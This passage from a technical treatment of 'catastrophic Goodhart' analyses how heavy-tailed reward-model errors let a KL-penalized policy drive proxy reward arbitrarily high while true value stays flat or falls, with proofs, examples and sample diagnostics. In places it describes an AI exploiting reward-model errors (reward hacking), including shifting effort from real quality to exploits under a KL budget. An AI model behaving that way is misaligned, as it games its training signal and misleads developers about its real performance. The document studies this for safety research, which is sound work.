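E0[exp(log X/β)] = E0[X^(1/β)]

which is simply a moment of X. Taking logarithms thus turns the condition that the MGF be finite into a condition on moments, and a lognormal error satisfies it for every β. The optimal policy makes the error lognormal again, with μ raised by σ²/β.

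If X is a Weibull error with shape k and scale λ, then (X/λ)^k is exponential with mean 1, so the penalized problem with this transformed error has an optimum when β is above 1. Raising X/λ to a positive power smaller than k gives a tail thinner than exponential, so an optimum exists at every β.

A designer can transform only the proxy reward U, because X is unknown. U may be negative, and the logarithm is then undefined. A sign-preserving power is also defined for negative U and, like any increasing transformation, does not change which sample best-of-n selects.

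Transforming the reward changes how the objective values risk. For example, one policy might always score 10, while another scores 10,000 1% of the time and 1 otherwise. The second has the higher mean, about 101, but its mean logarithm is only 0.09, against 2.3 for the first. Maximizing the mean logarithm therefore selects the first policy, which is the better choice if the score of 10,000 is an error but gives up most of what the designers wanted if that score is true value.

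Kwa and colleagues raise this objection using a stock-trading agent. Its proper reward is profit, and financial returns are heavy-tailed. Clipping the reward to a bounded interval removes the agent's incentive to account for huge gains or losses. Suppose a strategy earns $1 on 99.9% of days and loses $10,000 on the rest. It loses about $9 a day on average, but if the reward is clipped at $100 in both directions, it appears to earn about 90 cents a day.

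The penalized problem requires a cap only on high scores, so a designer could avoid that mistake by leaving losses unclipped. The cap would still remove the incentive to pursue rare, very large profits. Kwa and colleagues accept clipping when the reward was never the true goal, as in Atari games, where researchers routinely clip changes in score to between −1 and 1.

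## The formal classes: heavy-tailed, long-tailed and subexponential

A KL penalty fails whenever the proxy reward has no MGF, however irregular its tail is. Other results about reward error hold only for smoother tails, which are described by two narrower classes of heavy-tailed distributions, long-tailed and subexponential. Foss, Korshunov and Zachary (2013), in *An Introduction to Heavy-Tailed and Subexponential Distributions*, show that every subexponential distribution is long-tailed and every long-tailed distribution is heavy-tailed, but neither converse is true.

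The three classes are easiest to compare through the hazard function

R(x) = log(1/F̄(x))

which is the KL divergence, in nats, of the earlier policy that always produces errors above x. Its slope is the hazard rate, written q(x) from here on.

### Heavy-tailed

Heavy-tailed errors are those with no MGF. Foss and colleagues show that an error is heavy-tailed exactly when R(x)/x keeps returning arbitrarily close to zero as x grows:

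lim inf R(x)/x = 0

Suppose first that the MGF is finite at some positive t. Markov's inequality then gives F̄(x) ≤ E[exp(tX)]·exp(−tx), so R(x) is at least tx minus a constant, and the limit inferior of R(x)/x is positive. Conversely, suppose that R(x) ≥ bx for some positive b and all large x. The tail is then at most exp(−bx) for those x, so the MGF is finite for every positive t below b.

A heavy tail exceeds every decaying exponential at arbitrarily large values. Between those values, it may fall far below the exponential over long ranges.

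The error is heavy-tailed if its hazard rate falls to zero and light-tailed if the rate stays above some positive constant. The density is a less reliable guide, because it can fail to decay even when the tail is light. Foss and colleagues give a density that equals 1 on an interval of length 2⁻ⁿ after each positive whole number n and 0 elsewhere. The tail function halves with each step of 1, so the MGF is finite for t below log 2.

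### Long-tailed

An error is long-tailed if, for every fixed y,

F̄(x+y)/F̄(x) → 1

as x grows. The ratio is the chance that an error already known to exceed x also exceeds x + y. For an exponential error with mean 1, an error above x has a 37% chance of also being above x + 1, whatever x is. For the Weibull error with k = ½ and λ = 1, the chance is 95% at x = 100 and 99.5% at x = 10,000.

In terms of the hazard function R, an error is long-tailed when R(x+1) − R(x) tends to zero as x grows. R(x)/x is roughly the average of these increments, so it also tends to zero, which makes every long-tailed error heavy-tailed. For an optimizer, this means that for any β, one more point of error adds less than 1/β nats to the divergence once the error is large enough.

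Some heavy-tailed errors do not have this property. Let X take only the values 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, with

P(X = 2^j) proportional to exp(−2^(j/2))

An error X that takes only powers of two as values, with P(X ≥ 2^j) = exp(−2^(j/2)) for every integer j, matches the Weibull tail exp(−√x) at those points. Every moment is finite, because 2^(jn)·exp(−2^(j/2)) shrinks rapidly for large j. The MGF is infinite at every positive t, because the terms exp(t·2^j − 2^(j/2)) grow without limit. But the tail function F̄(x) = P(X > x) falls in steps, and for large x each step removes nearly all the remaining probability. At 1,024 the tail drops by a factor of more than 500,000, so an error above 1,023 has almost no chance of being above 1,024. The ratio F̄(x+1)/F̄(x) equals 1 inside the gaps and tends to 0 at the steps, so it has no limit as x grows.

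The KL-penalized problem diverges for this error just as it does for the Weibull. Moving from an error of 1,024 to one of 2,048 takes 13 extra nats and gains 1,024 points, which far exceeds the added penalty at β = 10. But unlike the Weibull, this distribution has no errors between those two values, so an optimizer cannot make the move gradually.

### Subexponential

Let X₁ and X₂ be independent copies of a nonnegative error X. The error is subexponential if

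P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X > x) → 2

The larger of the two copies exceeds x with probability 2F̄(x) − F̄(x)², which is also close to 2F̄(x) when x is large. The definition therefore means that when the sum exceeds a large x, one term almost certainly exceeds x by itself.

The next table gives the chance that one term alone exceeds x, given that the sum does, for the Weibull error with k = ½ and the exponential error with mean 1.

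| x | Weibull, k = ½ | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | 87% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 0.02% |

The hazard function R explains the contrast. For the Weibull, a single error of 100 has R(100) = 10, while two errors of 50 have R(50) + R(50) = 14.1, so a sum of 100 is far more likely to come from one large error than from two equal ones. For the exponential, every split of 100 into two parts gives the same total, and in most splits both errors are below 100. For a normal error, the even split is the most probable.

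Since the sum of two nonnegative terms is at least as large as either, the lower limit of the ratio is at least 2. Foss and Korshunov (2006) proved that it is exactly 2 for every heavy-tailed distribution on the positive half-line. A heavy-tailed nonnegative error is therefore subexponential whenever the ratio has a limit. The ratio has no limit for the error on the powers of two. It is close to 2 just below 1,024 and above a million at 1,024.

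Subexponential errors are always long-tailed. To prove this, condition on the value of one copy, which gives

P(X₁ + X₂ > x)/F̄(x) = 1 + E[ F̄(x − X₂)/F̄(x) ; X₂ ≤ x ]

where the expectation counts only cases with X₂ ≤ x. The ratio inside it is at least 1 when X₂ is at most y, and at least F̄(x−y)/F̄(x) when X₂ lies between y and x. Hence

P(X₁ + X₂ > x)/F̄(x) ≥ 1 + F(y) + (F(x) − F(y))·F̄(x−y)/F̄(x)

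where F = 1 − F̄. The left side tends to 2 and F(x) tends to 1. If F̄(x−y)/F̄(x) stayed above 1 by some fixed amount at arbitrarily large x, the right side would exceed 2 there. So the ratio tends to 1.

According to Baltrunas, Omey and Van Gulck, Chistyakov first studied the subexponential class in 1964, and Teugels and Pitman developed it further. The class is called subexponential because exp(ax)·F̄(x) tends to infinity for every positive a. Pitman (1980) remarks in *Subexponential Distribution Functions* that all long-tailed distributions have this property, so it would have been logical to call them all subexponential.

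### Errors that can be negative

Reward errors can be positive or negative, so a ratio of 2 does not guarantee a heavy tail. Foss and colleagues give a light-tailed counterexample, X = Y − log 2, where Y is nonnegative with tail exp(−y)/(1+y)² and E[exp(Y)] = 2. The shift by log 2 makes E[exp(X)] = 1, so the ratio for two independent copies of X tends to 2·E[exp(X)] = 2. But X has a finite MGF up to t = 1, so the penalized problem has an optimum for every β above 1.

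For errors of either sign, the definition therefore requires X to be long-tailed and the ratio to tend to 2. Equivalently, replacing every negative error with zero must give a subexponential variable. Only the upper tail matters under this definition, as in the KL-penalized problem.

### Pitman's criterion

Checking the definition directly requires the distribution of a sum. Pitman's criterion uses only the hazard rate. If q(x) eventually decreases to 0, and

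exp(x·q(x))·f(x)

has a finite integral over positive x, where f is the density of X, then X is subexponential.

The proof is short if q decreases everywhere, and Pitman reduces the general case to this one. For a nonnegative error,

P(X₁ + X₂ > x)/F̄(x) = 1 + ∫ exp( R(x) − R(x−y) )·f(y) dy

with y running from 0 to x, so the task is to show that the integral tends to 1. Take the part with y below x/2 first. R(x) − R(x−y) is the rise of R over an interval of length y that begins at x − y, beyond y itself. Because the slope q is decreasing, this rise is at most y·q(y), and the integrand never exceeds exp(y·q(y))·f(y), whose integral is finite. For any fixed y the rise tends to 0 as x grows, so the integrand tends to f(y). By the dominated convergence theorem, this part of the integral tends to the total probability, 1.

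In the part with y above x/2, we swap y and x − y. Since f(y) = q(y)·exp(−R(y)), the new integrand is the previous one with the factor q(y) replaced by q(x−y). It obeys the same bound and tends to 0 for each fixed y, so the integral over this part also tends to 0, and the ratio tends to 2.

For a Weibull error with λ = 1, x·q(x) = k·x^k, so the product in the criterion is

k·x^(k−1)·exp( −(1−k)·x^k )

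Its integral is 1/(1−k), which is 2 for k = ½ and 10 for k = 0.9, and tends to infinity as k approaches 1.

For a lognormal error, x·q(x) is close to (log x − μ)/σ² when x is large, so exp(x·q(x)) grows about like x^(1/σ²). Every moment of a lognormal is finite, which means that its density times any power of x has a finite integral, so the criterion holds for every σ.

Knowing that a distribution is subexponential is not enough to determine how large a sum must be before a single large term typically accounts for most of it. For two independent lognormal draws with μ = 0 and σ = 0.1, an even split remains the most probable way to reach a given total until the total passes about 5.4. The probability that their sum exceeds this value is below 10⁻⁴⁰.

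### Other members with all moments finite

Actuaries use two further families, named after Gunnar Benktander, which start from the mean excess. This is the average amount by which an error exceeds x, given that it does exceed x. It is constant for an exponential error. The first Benktander family has mean excess x/(a + 2b·log x) and the tail

F̄(x) = (1 + (2b/a)·log x)·exp( −b·(log x)² − (a+1)·log x )

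for x of at least 1, with positive a and b satisfying a(a+1) ≥ 2b. The second has mean excess x^(1−b)/a and the tail

F̄(x) = x^(b−1)·exp( (a/b)·(1 − x^b) )

with a positive and b between 0 and 1. The first resembles a lognormal and the second a Weibull with shape b. Pitman's criterion covers both, by nearly the same calculations.

Pitman's own example lies closer to the exponential. For any m above 0, let

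F̄(x) = exp( −x/(log x)^m )

when x is large. Here R(x) exceeds x·q(x) by m·x/(log x)^(m+1), which grows fast enough to make the integral finite. All such tails are therefore subexponential. Pitman notes that Teugels had stated in 1975 that this was true only for m above 1.

| Error | x·q(x) for large x | Mean excess at x = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, μ = 0, σ = 1 | about log x | 1,186 |
| Benktander, first family, a = b = 1 | about 2·log x + 2 | 515 |
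| Weibull, k = ½, λ = 1 | ½·√x | 202 |
| Benktander, second family, a = 1, b = ½ | √x + ½ | 100 |
| exp(−x/log x) | x/log x − x/(log x)² | about 10 |
| Exponential, mean 1 (not a member) | x | 1 |

For the tail exp(−x/log x), the crossover point is exp(β), which is about 22,000 for β = 10 and 485 million for β = 20. Strengthening the penalty therefore pushes the dangerous region much further into the tail. Long-tailed distributions can come even closer to an exponential. Foss and colleagues point out that the distribution remains long-tailed if the logarithm is replaced with the logarithm of a logarithm, or with any number of further repetitions.

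### Long-tailed but not subexponential

Pitman also constructed a long-tailed distribution that is not subexponential. Its tail consists of exponential pieces with hazard rates 1, ½, ⅓ and so on. Because the hazard rate falls to zero, the distribution is long-tailed. Piece n has length 2n·exp(R), where R is the value of the hazard function at its start, so the first piece is 2 long, the second about 30 and the third about 116 million.

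On a piece this long, sums behave much as they do for exponential errors. A large total can split into two moderate terms in so many ways that these splits matter as much as a single large term. The two-copy ratio is above 3 at the end of every piece, so it cannot tend to 2. All moments of this distribution are finite, but it has no MGF, so a KL penalty fails for it too.

Foss and colleagues consider heavy-tailed distributions pathological if they are not subexponential, and expect every heavy-tailed distribution met in practice to be subexponential. That is a reasonable default for smooth quantities such as insurance losses, but it is less certain for reward errors. An output that triggers a flaw in the reward model may score far above all ordinary outputs, with no scores in between, and a series of such flaws could produce a tail with gaps.

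### A limit or an upper limit

Kwa and colleagues' narrower definition of "heavy-tailed" requires that R(x)/x tend to 0, where R is the hazard function. The textbook definition requires only that R(x)/x have a lower limit of 0 as x grows. Under the textbook definition, exp(sx)·F̄(x) is therefore unbounded for every positive s but need not tend to infinity.

The error on the powers of two satisfies both definitions, although it is not long-tailed. An error with wider gaps between its possible values can satisfy one definition but not the other. One example takes the values 2, 16, 65,536 and so on, each the fourth power of the one before, with probabilities proportional to exp(−√x). Just below a possible value x, R is about √x, as for a Weibull error. At x, R jumps to about x², because the next possible value is x⁴. The MGF is infinite, but exp(sx)·F̄(x) falls to nearly zero at each possible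 value, so the stricter definition excludes this error.

Kwa and colleagues' c/t construction still works if one chooses the thresholds with care. Only one step of its proof needs more than a finite base mean. That step concerns the part of the divergence from extreme outputs, which is at most

c·R(t)/t

Since the lower limit of R(t)/t is 0, some sequence of thresholds grows without bound while R(t)/t tends to 0 along it. Along this sequence, the divergence tends to 0 and the mean still rises by at least c in the limit. Theorem 1 therefore holds for every error with a finite mean and no MGF.

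For the error with fourth-power gaps and c = 10, a threshold of 65,535 gives a divergence of 0.04 nats. Raising the threshold to 65,536 increases the divergence to about 655,000 nats, because the smallest error above that threshold is 1.8 × 10¹⁹.

Gaps can also affect a safeguard that scores each output with two reward models and keeps the lower score. If the two errors are independent and long-tailed, Foss and colleagues' results imply that the smaller error is long-tailed as well, so the combined reward has no MGF unless the true value cancels the error. Without the long-tailed condition, the smaller error can have an MGF even when neither error has one on its own. For example, let the first error have the fourth-power gaps, and let the second follow the same rule on the points 4, 256, 2³² and so on, which are the squares of the first error's points. The hazard function of the smaller error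 is the sum of the two hazard functions, and at every x at least one of them is about x or more, so the smaller error has an MGF.

### Which result needs which class

| Result | Condition on the error's upper tail |
|---|---|
| The penalized objective has no upper bound at any β, and no KL budget limits the mean | no MGF |
| The c/t construction works with any thresholds that grow without limit | R(x)/x tends to 0 |
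| Far enough out, each extra point of error adds less than 1/β nats | long-tailed |
| Adding an independent true value with a negligible upper tail leaves the far tail unchanged | subexponential |
| Selecting outputs with very high scores leaves the average true value at its base level | subexponential, with a much thinner tail for V |

The first three rows treat the true value as constant, so the reward has the same tail as the error. In the fourth row, "negligible" means that F̄_V(x)/F̄_X(x) tends to 0, where F̄_V and F̄_X are the tail functions of V and X. Foss and colleagues show that V + X is then subexponential and that the ratio of its tail function to X's tends to 1. For example, if the true value is normal and the error is independent and lognormal, the proxy reward has the same far tail as the error.

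The sum of two independent subexponential variables need not be subexponential. Foss and colleagues cite a counterexample by Leslie. The sum is subexponential if one tail is at most a constant multiple of the other. The total error of a reward model with two independent sources of subexponential error could therefore fall outside the class, though it would still have no MGF.

The last row is Kwa and colleagues' theorem on conditioning, which also assumes that X and V are independent. Their statement defines "subexponential" by the ratio of 2 alone, which is too weak when errors can have either sign. The light-tailed variable X = Y − log 2 from above satisfies this definition, and a standard normal V has a thin enough tail. But F̄_X(x−v)/F̄_X(x) tends to exp(v) instead of 1, so selecting for high scores also favors high true values, and the average of V rises from 0 to 1. The textbook's two-part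 definition excludes this counterexample because it also requires a long tail.

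## What happens to the true value when the error is subexponential

A heavy-tailed error lets the proxy reward U rise without limit, but the true value V may rise, fall or stay the same. The change in V depends partly on how far the policy moves from the base policy.

### A small divergence leaves V almost unchanged

Let m be the mean of V under the base policy. V is sub-Gaussian with scale s if

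E0[exp(λ(V − m))] ≤ exp(λ²s²/2)

for every λ, positive or negative. A normal variable meets this condition with s equal to its standard deviation, and a grade between 0 and 10 meets it with s = 5. The bound derived earlier for normal errors then applies to V in both directions:

|E_π[V] − m| ≤ s·√(2·KL)

Mroueh proves the upper half for any sub-Gaussian reward, and applying it to −V gives the lower half.

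At a threshold of one million, the c/t construction raises the mean of a lognormal error by about 10 at a divergence of 0.0009 nats. At that divergence, the mean of V can move by at most 0.04s, or 0.2 points for the grade.

The limit is tighter for this policy. The outputs above the threshold have a base probability of about 10⁻⁴³, and the average of V over a set that rare can differ from m by at most about 14s. The new policy produces such outputs once in 100,000 attempts, so the mean of V moves by at most about 0.00014s.

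Kwa and colleagues prove a more general version as their Theorem 2. If V is light-tailed, limiting the KL divergence limits the mean of V, and that mean approaches its value under the base policy as the divergence goes to zero. Their Corollary 1 adds the c/t construction to show that if V is light-tailed and the error makes U heavy-tailed, some sequence of policies raises E[U] to infinity while the divergence goes to zero and E[V] approaches a value no higher than the base policy's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. Neither result requires V and X to be independent.

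The name comes from an earlier post by Thomas and Kwa, *When is Goodhart catastrophic* (2023). A commenter objected that ending up where one started is not a catastrophe. The reply was that the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting", a network's loss of an old skill while learning a new one, and that a model no better aligned than its base model would be a bad result for its developer.

V is guaranteed to stay near its starting level only if its lower tail is also light. If V is the negative of a lognormal variable, the c/t construction can lower its mean by 10 with the same KL divergence of 0.0009 nats.

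### Keeping only the highest scores

Selecting strongly for high scores moves the policy much further from the base policy, so the bound s·√(2·KL) allows large changes in V. Kwa and colleagues model this selection by keeping only outputs whose proxy reward is at least t.

Their Theorem 5 assumes that V and X are independent, that V has a finite mean, and that X is subexponential, in the sense that includes a long tail. It also requires V's tail to be thinner than X's by more than a factor of t:

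t^p·F̄_V(t)/F̄_X(t) → 0 for some p above 1

Under these conditions, E0[V | U ≥ t] tends to E0[V]. Very strong selection for the proxy reward then gains nothing in true value.

When V is normal with standard deviation s, integration by parts gives an exact formula for every threshold:

E0[V | U ≥ t] − m = s²·q_U(t)

where q_U is the hazard rate of U. If the error is normal, this rate grows with t and V rises without limit. If the error is exponential with mean 1, the rate approaches 1 and V settles s² above its base level. If the error is lognormal, the rate eventually falls to zero. The table takes a standard normal V and a lognormal error with μ = 0 and σ = 1.

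| Threshold t | Share of outputs kept | Mean of V among them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 0.63 |
| 5 | 6% | 0.44 |
| 10 | 1.1% | 0.27 |
| 100 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.048 |
| 1,000 | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 0.007 |

The best threshold here is close to 2. Keeping fewer than about the top third of outputs lowers the average true value, although that average never falls below V's base mean of 0.

Kwa and colleagues found the same rise and fall in a simulation of best-of-n with independent V and X, for n up to 65,536. V was normal or had a Student t-distribution with ten degrees of freedom, and its standard deviation was twice the error's. With normal errors, V kept rising with n. With lognormal or Student t errors, V began to decline at an n between about 100 and 1,000 in five of six cases, and at a much larger n in the sixth. With errors from a Lévy distribution, whose mean is infinite, V never rose clearly above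 zero.

### The four regions of the proof

If f_V is the density of V, its mean among the selected outputs is

∫ v·f_V(v)·Q(v) dv / ∫ f_V(v)·Q(v) dv, where Q(v) = F̄_X(t − v)/F̄_X(t)

The weight Q(v) measures how much selection favors outputs with true value v over those with true value 0. If Q were 1 everywhere, selection would leave the distribution of V unchanged. The proof shows that Q is close to 1 for likely values of V, and that the remaining values contribute almost nothing.

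To do so, it splits the range of V at −h, h and t − h. Here h grows with t, but slowly enough that the error's tail barely changes over a distance h. For a lognormal error, h can be the cube root of t. At t = 1,000, h is then 10, and a standard normal V contributes the following.

| True value | Smallest error that reaches the threshold | Contribution to the mean of V |
|---|---|---|
| below −10 | more than 1,010 | less than 10⁻²² in size |
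| −10 to 10 | 990 to 1,010 | 0.007 |
| 10 to 990 | 10 to 990 | less than 10⁻²² |
| above 990 | less than 10 | less than 10⁻²¹²⁰⁰⁰ |

Values below −h matter little for any V with a finite mean. They are rare, and selection makes them rarer because they require an even larger error to reach the threshold.

For values of V between −h and h, the proof uses the long tail of X. An error above 990 is only 7% more likely than one above 1,000, so Q stays between 0.93 and 1.07. Selection therefore shifts V only slightly toward higher values.

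When V lies between h and t − h, both V and X must be fairly large. For a subexponential error, a huge sum almost always comes from one huge term, so such outputs are rare. The proof requires their share of the selected outputs to shrink faster than 1/t, because each can add almost t to the total of V.

When the true value V is above t − h, the output needs little or no error to reach the threshold. Such outputs have a V of about t, so their share must also shrink faster than 1/t. The condition on V's tail ensures this, and p must exceed 1 so that the contribution from values far above t vanishes too.

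### How much thinner V's tail must be

The average true value of the selected outputs can grow without limit even when V has a thinner tail than X and almost all of those outputs score high because of error. For example, take the power laws F̄_X(x) = x⁻³ and F̄_V(x) = x^(−3.5). At t = 10,000, only about 1% of the selected outputs score high because of V, but their true values average 14,000. They raise the mean of V by about 140, and this gain grows like √t.

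*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* also studies independent power laws. It finds that the correlation between V and U among top scores tends to 1 if V has the thicker tail, and reports a negative correlation if X does. The second result depends on the paper's claim that a constant in its formula is positive, but the constant is negative when the two exponents differ by less than 1. The correlation in the example above is therefore positive.

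Suppose now that V and X are independent lognormals with the same parameters. Swapping them leaves U unchanged, so both have the same mean among the selected outputs, which is at least t/2. For large t, V supplies almost the whole score in half of these outputs, and X does in the other half. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* illustrates this even split with densities proportional to exp(−√|x|).

The post then makes every percentile of V half as large as the corresponding percentile of X, and the mean of V returns to its base value in the limit. This result holds for the post's density, but not for every lognormal. Halving a lognormal makes its tail thinner by a factor of about t^(0.69/σ²), so the condition of Theorem 5 holds only if σ is below about 0.83. With μ = 0 and σ = 1 for X, the mean of V rises from about 8 at t = 1,000 to about 57 at t = 1,000,000. If V instead has a smaller σ than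 X, its tail is thinner by more than any power of t, and its mean returns to the base value.

When V's tail is thicker than X's by more than a factor of t, the theorem applies with V and X swapped. The mean error then returns to its base level, and the selected outputs have very high true values.

*On Goodhart's law* gives numerical results for a V uniform between 0 and 1 and an independent lognormal error, in which the mean of V seems to rise, fall and then rise again as selection gets stronger. The paper warns that the computations may be unreliable and leaves the question open. Theorem 5 applies because V is bounded, so the mean of V must eventually return to ½, though perhaps only far beyond any realistic selection. For the σ of about 0.24 in the paper's plot, the mean is still about 0.58 when only one output in 10⁷² remains.

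### When V and X depend on each other

If X and V are dependent, the same two distributions can give opposite results. Suppose X is lognormal with μ = 0 and σ = 1, so that log X is standard normal. Among outputs with U of at least 1,000, the mean of V is about 7 if V = log X, about −7 if V = −log X, and 0.007 if V is standard normal and independent of X. Dependence matters little under the c/t construction, where the mean of V moves by only 0.00014 in either direction at a threshold of one million.

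Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, construct a case in which V falls to its lowest possible value. V is exponential with mean 1, and large errors become less likely as V rises:

P(X > x | V = v) = exp( −v·((x/η)^(b−1) − 1) ) for x above η

Averaged over V, the error has a power-law tail, (η/x)^(b−1). Among outputs whose error exceeds x, the mean of V is also (η/x)^(b−1), so it falls to 0 as x grows. A larger b makes the error's tail thinner and this conditional mean fall faster. But b also changes how strongly the error depends on V in this construction, so the result does not show that thinner tails are more harmful in general.

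The same method works for a lognormal error. Replacing (x/η)^(b−1) with 1/F̄(x) gives an error with tail F̄, and the mean of V among outputs with errors above x is again F̄(x). With σ = 1, this mean is about 0.01 at x = 10.

V can even fall without limit if the error has thicker tails where V is lower. In the construction from *On Goodhart's law* mentioned at the start, −V is exponential and, when V = v, the error's density falls like x to the power −(4 + 1/(1 − v)). The exponent is −5 at v = 0 and −4.1 at v = −9. As the threshold rises, scores above it come increasingly from outputs with very negative true values.

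Light tails do not prevent such losses either. When V and X are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c, Majka and El-Mhamdi show that for large t

E0[V | U ≥ t] ≈ t·(a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

The assumption that V has the larger variance makes a + c positive, so V rises with t. If X has the larger variance, c can be less than −a, so V can fall as t rises. For example, with a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, V falls by 0.25 for each one-point increase in t.

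The mean of V can stop rising as the threshold t increases, even when the error X averages zero at every true value. In a counterexample by Kwa and colleagues, V is standard normal, and X is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. If X had this normal distribution at every V, the mean of V among outputs scoring above t would rise like t/5. But outputs with V outside that range have no error, so nearly all extreme scores come from outputs with V between −1 and 1. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of the mean as 0, but it is 1, because a higher V within that range needs a smaller error to reach the threshold.

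In practice, the error probably depends on the true value V. One commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* pointed out that an expert may judge ordinary research proposals well and still be fooled by a highly manipulative one, and such errors do not behave like independent noise. Kwa and colleagues also accept that real errors probably depend on V, and they use this to explain why optimizing a reward model can lower the true value even when its scores look light-tailed.

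### Whether the error has the thicker tail

Readers also questioned the assumption that error has a heavier tail than true value. One objected that nothing shows this, and that true value may be just as heavy-tailed. If so, heavy-tailed error could lead to a catastrophe, a large gain or no change.

Kwa agreed that a KL limit alone does not determine the outcome when both the error and the true value are heavy-tailed, but expected the error to have the heavier tail by default. Kwa's reasons were that Goodhart's law is common in real life, that most metrics work only because people notice and correct their failures, and that reward hacking in reinforcement learning often produces very high scores. Kwa allowed for an exception when the reward model is as capable as the policy and developers keep updating the reward model. Kwa also thought that the dependence between error and true value would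 matter more than their relative tails, because the result depends mostly on the true value of outputs with extreme errors.

This evidence shows that large errors occur, but not how they compare with the largest true values. Whether the error has a thicker tail than the true value probably varies by task. Answer quality on a fixed grading scale is bounded, so any heavy-tailed error has a thicker tail. A trading agent's profit has no such bound, and its tail could be as thick as the error's.

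### Which policy training picks

An unbounded objective does not determine what happens to V. Suppose that V is normal and independent of X, and that the policy reweights outputs separately by V and by X. The penalized objective then splits into two parts:

( E[V] − β·KL_V ) + ( E[X] − β·KL_X )

where KL_V and KL_X are the divergences due to each reweighting. The part for X has no upper limit. The part for V is highest when the mean of V is s²/β above m, which improves the objective by only s²/(2β). With s = 1 and β = 10, that is 0.05 points. Lowering V by five points would cost 130 points, but a larger exploited error can make up any finite loss. Policies with arbitrarily high objectives therefore exist with V above, at or below its base level.

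If reward and divergence both grow during training, as Kwa and colleagues expect, V might grow too. Zhang and colleagues ran training with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and used scores from a stronger reward model as a stand-in for true value. These scores rose and then collapsed, instead of staying flat as in Corollary 1.

Kwa and colleagues think the bad outcome is more likely when training caps the KL divergence or adjusts β to hold it near a target. In their informal model, an AI can change the quality of its answers, how often it exploits an error and how large that error is. Once the mean reward is high, an AI that needs to reduce its divergence gives up much less reward by lowering quality than by exploiting errors less often.

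In the earlier lognormal example, with a threshold of one million, each extra nat used to make extreme errors more frequent gains over 11,000 points. Raising the mean of a standard normal V gains only 1/v points per nat once the mean is v above its base level. An optimizer with a fixed KL budget would therefore shift divergence from V to X until v fell below 0.0001. With a fixed β there is no such tradeoff, because divergence used on V does not reduce the amount available for X.

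Kwa and colleagues also expect harm whenever E[U] becomes very large, whichever method produced it. If V and X compete for limited resources, an output with an enormous error may have less true value as a result.

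## Why the usual checks on samples miss these tails

A developer who suspects heavy-tailed reward errors can sample outputs from the base policy and examine their scores, but most standard checks give reassuring results for lognormal and Weibull errors. The examples below assume the true value is constant, so the scores have the same tail as the error. Unless stated otherwise, the lognormal error has μ = 0 and σ = 1, and the Weibull error has k = ½ and λ = 1.

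### Variance, kurtosis and tests of normality

The variance of a finite sample is always finite, even when the true variance is infinite, so analysts look for instability in the sample variance. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2015) shows by simulation that when the true variance is infinite, the sample variance grows greatly as draws accumulate. Lognormal and Weibull errors have finite variance, so their sample variance settles down and they pass this check.

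The true excess kurtosis is 111 for the lognormal error and 85 for the Weibull, compared with 6 for an exponential error, but samples usually understate it. The lognormal's fourth moment comes mostly from errors near 55, and only one draw in 32,000 is that large. Without the largest 0.1% of errors, the lognormal's excess kurtosis would be about 19, so a sample of 1,000 typically has an excess kurtosis of roughly that size. A sample of 100 can never reach 111, because the excess kurtosis of n numbers cannot exceed about n − 5.

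Even the exact kurtosis would not be enough to tell whether an error is heavy-tailed. An error that equals 1 with probability 1% and 0 otherwise is bounded, yet its excess kurtosis is 95, compared with 0.16 for the heavy-tailed lognormal with σ = 0.1.

Histograms are least reliable in the tail. Rácz, Ruppert and Filip (2020), in *Estimation of heavy tails in optical non-linear processes*, point out that the rightmost bins hold few or no observations and that the choice of bins strongly affects the result. A histogram can also hide a ceiling on the data. In their model of a saturated light detector, the ceiling only slightly raises the last bin, but it appears as a clear cutoff on a plot of the share of observations above each level. A histogram of clipped rewards could hide the clipping in the same way.

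The result of a normality test depends on the sample size. The lognormal with σ = 0.1 has a skewness of 0.30, and the standard error of the sample skewness is about √(6/n) for normal data. A test based on skewness would therefore usually fail to reject normality with 100 draws from this lognormal and almost always reject it with 1,000. Rejection doesn't show whether the errors have an MGF, since the test would also reject exponential errors, which have one.

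Normal quantile plots have the same limitation. They plot the sorted scores against the values expected from a normal sample, so the points curve upward when the upper tail is thicker than normal, whether it is exponential or lognormal. For a lognormal with σ = 0.1 the curve is slight, because the largest of 30,000 draws is typically near 1.49, compared with about 1.41 for a normal distribution with the same mean and variance.

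### The Hill estimator

The Hill estimator measures the index of a power law. Sort the scores so that X₍₁₎ is the largest, and choose a number m of top scores. Then

H(m) = (1/m) · Σ log( X₍ᵢ₎ / X₍ₘ₊₁₎ ), with i from 1 to m

The Hill estimator H(m) is the average log-excess over a threshold, as *Distinguishing subsampled power laws from other heavy-tailed distributions* (2024) describes it. If F̄(x) = C·x^(−α), the logarithm of X has an exponential tail, and its average excess is 1/α at every threshold. H(m) therefore estimates 1/α, with a standard error of (1/α)/√m. A Hill plot shows H(m), or its reciprocal, for many values of m. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) describes the usual procedure of taking the estimate from a stable region of the plot, and warns that the plot can mislead.

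Extreme-value theory explains how the estimator behaves for other tails. If the largest of n draws has a limiting distribution after suitable shifting and rescaling, the limit is one of three types, labeled by an index γ. Power laws have γ = 1/α. Bounded variables such as the beta distribution have a negative γ. The type with γ = 0 is the Gumbel class, and it contains the normal, the exponential, the lognormal and the Weibull. (Confusingly, the type with negative γ is also named after Weibull.)

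According to *A Discussion on Mean Excess Plots* (Ghosh and Resnick, 2009), the mean excess M(u) of every distribution in the Gumbel class grows more slowly than the threshold u. When divided by M(u), excesses over a high threshold approach an exponential distribution with mean 1. For large u, M(u) is about 1/u for a standard normal error, exactly 1 for an exponential error with mean 1, 2√u + 2 for the Weibull error and about u/log u for the lognormal.

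For smooth tails like these, the error has an MGF if M(u) stays bounded and has none if M(u) grows to infinity. Dividing by M(u) removes this difference. All four errors have index γ = 0, so we could not tell which of them have an MGF even if we knew the index exactly.

In practice, H(m) is positive whatever the distribution, as Rácz and colleagues note. In the Gumbel class, it is roughly M(u)/u at the threshold u, and this ratio approaches zero very slowly. The table gives the expected value of H(m) in a very large sample.

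| Share of scores used | Power law, α = 3 | Lognormal | Weibull | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
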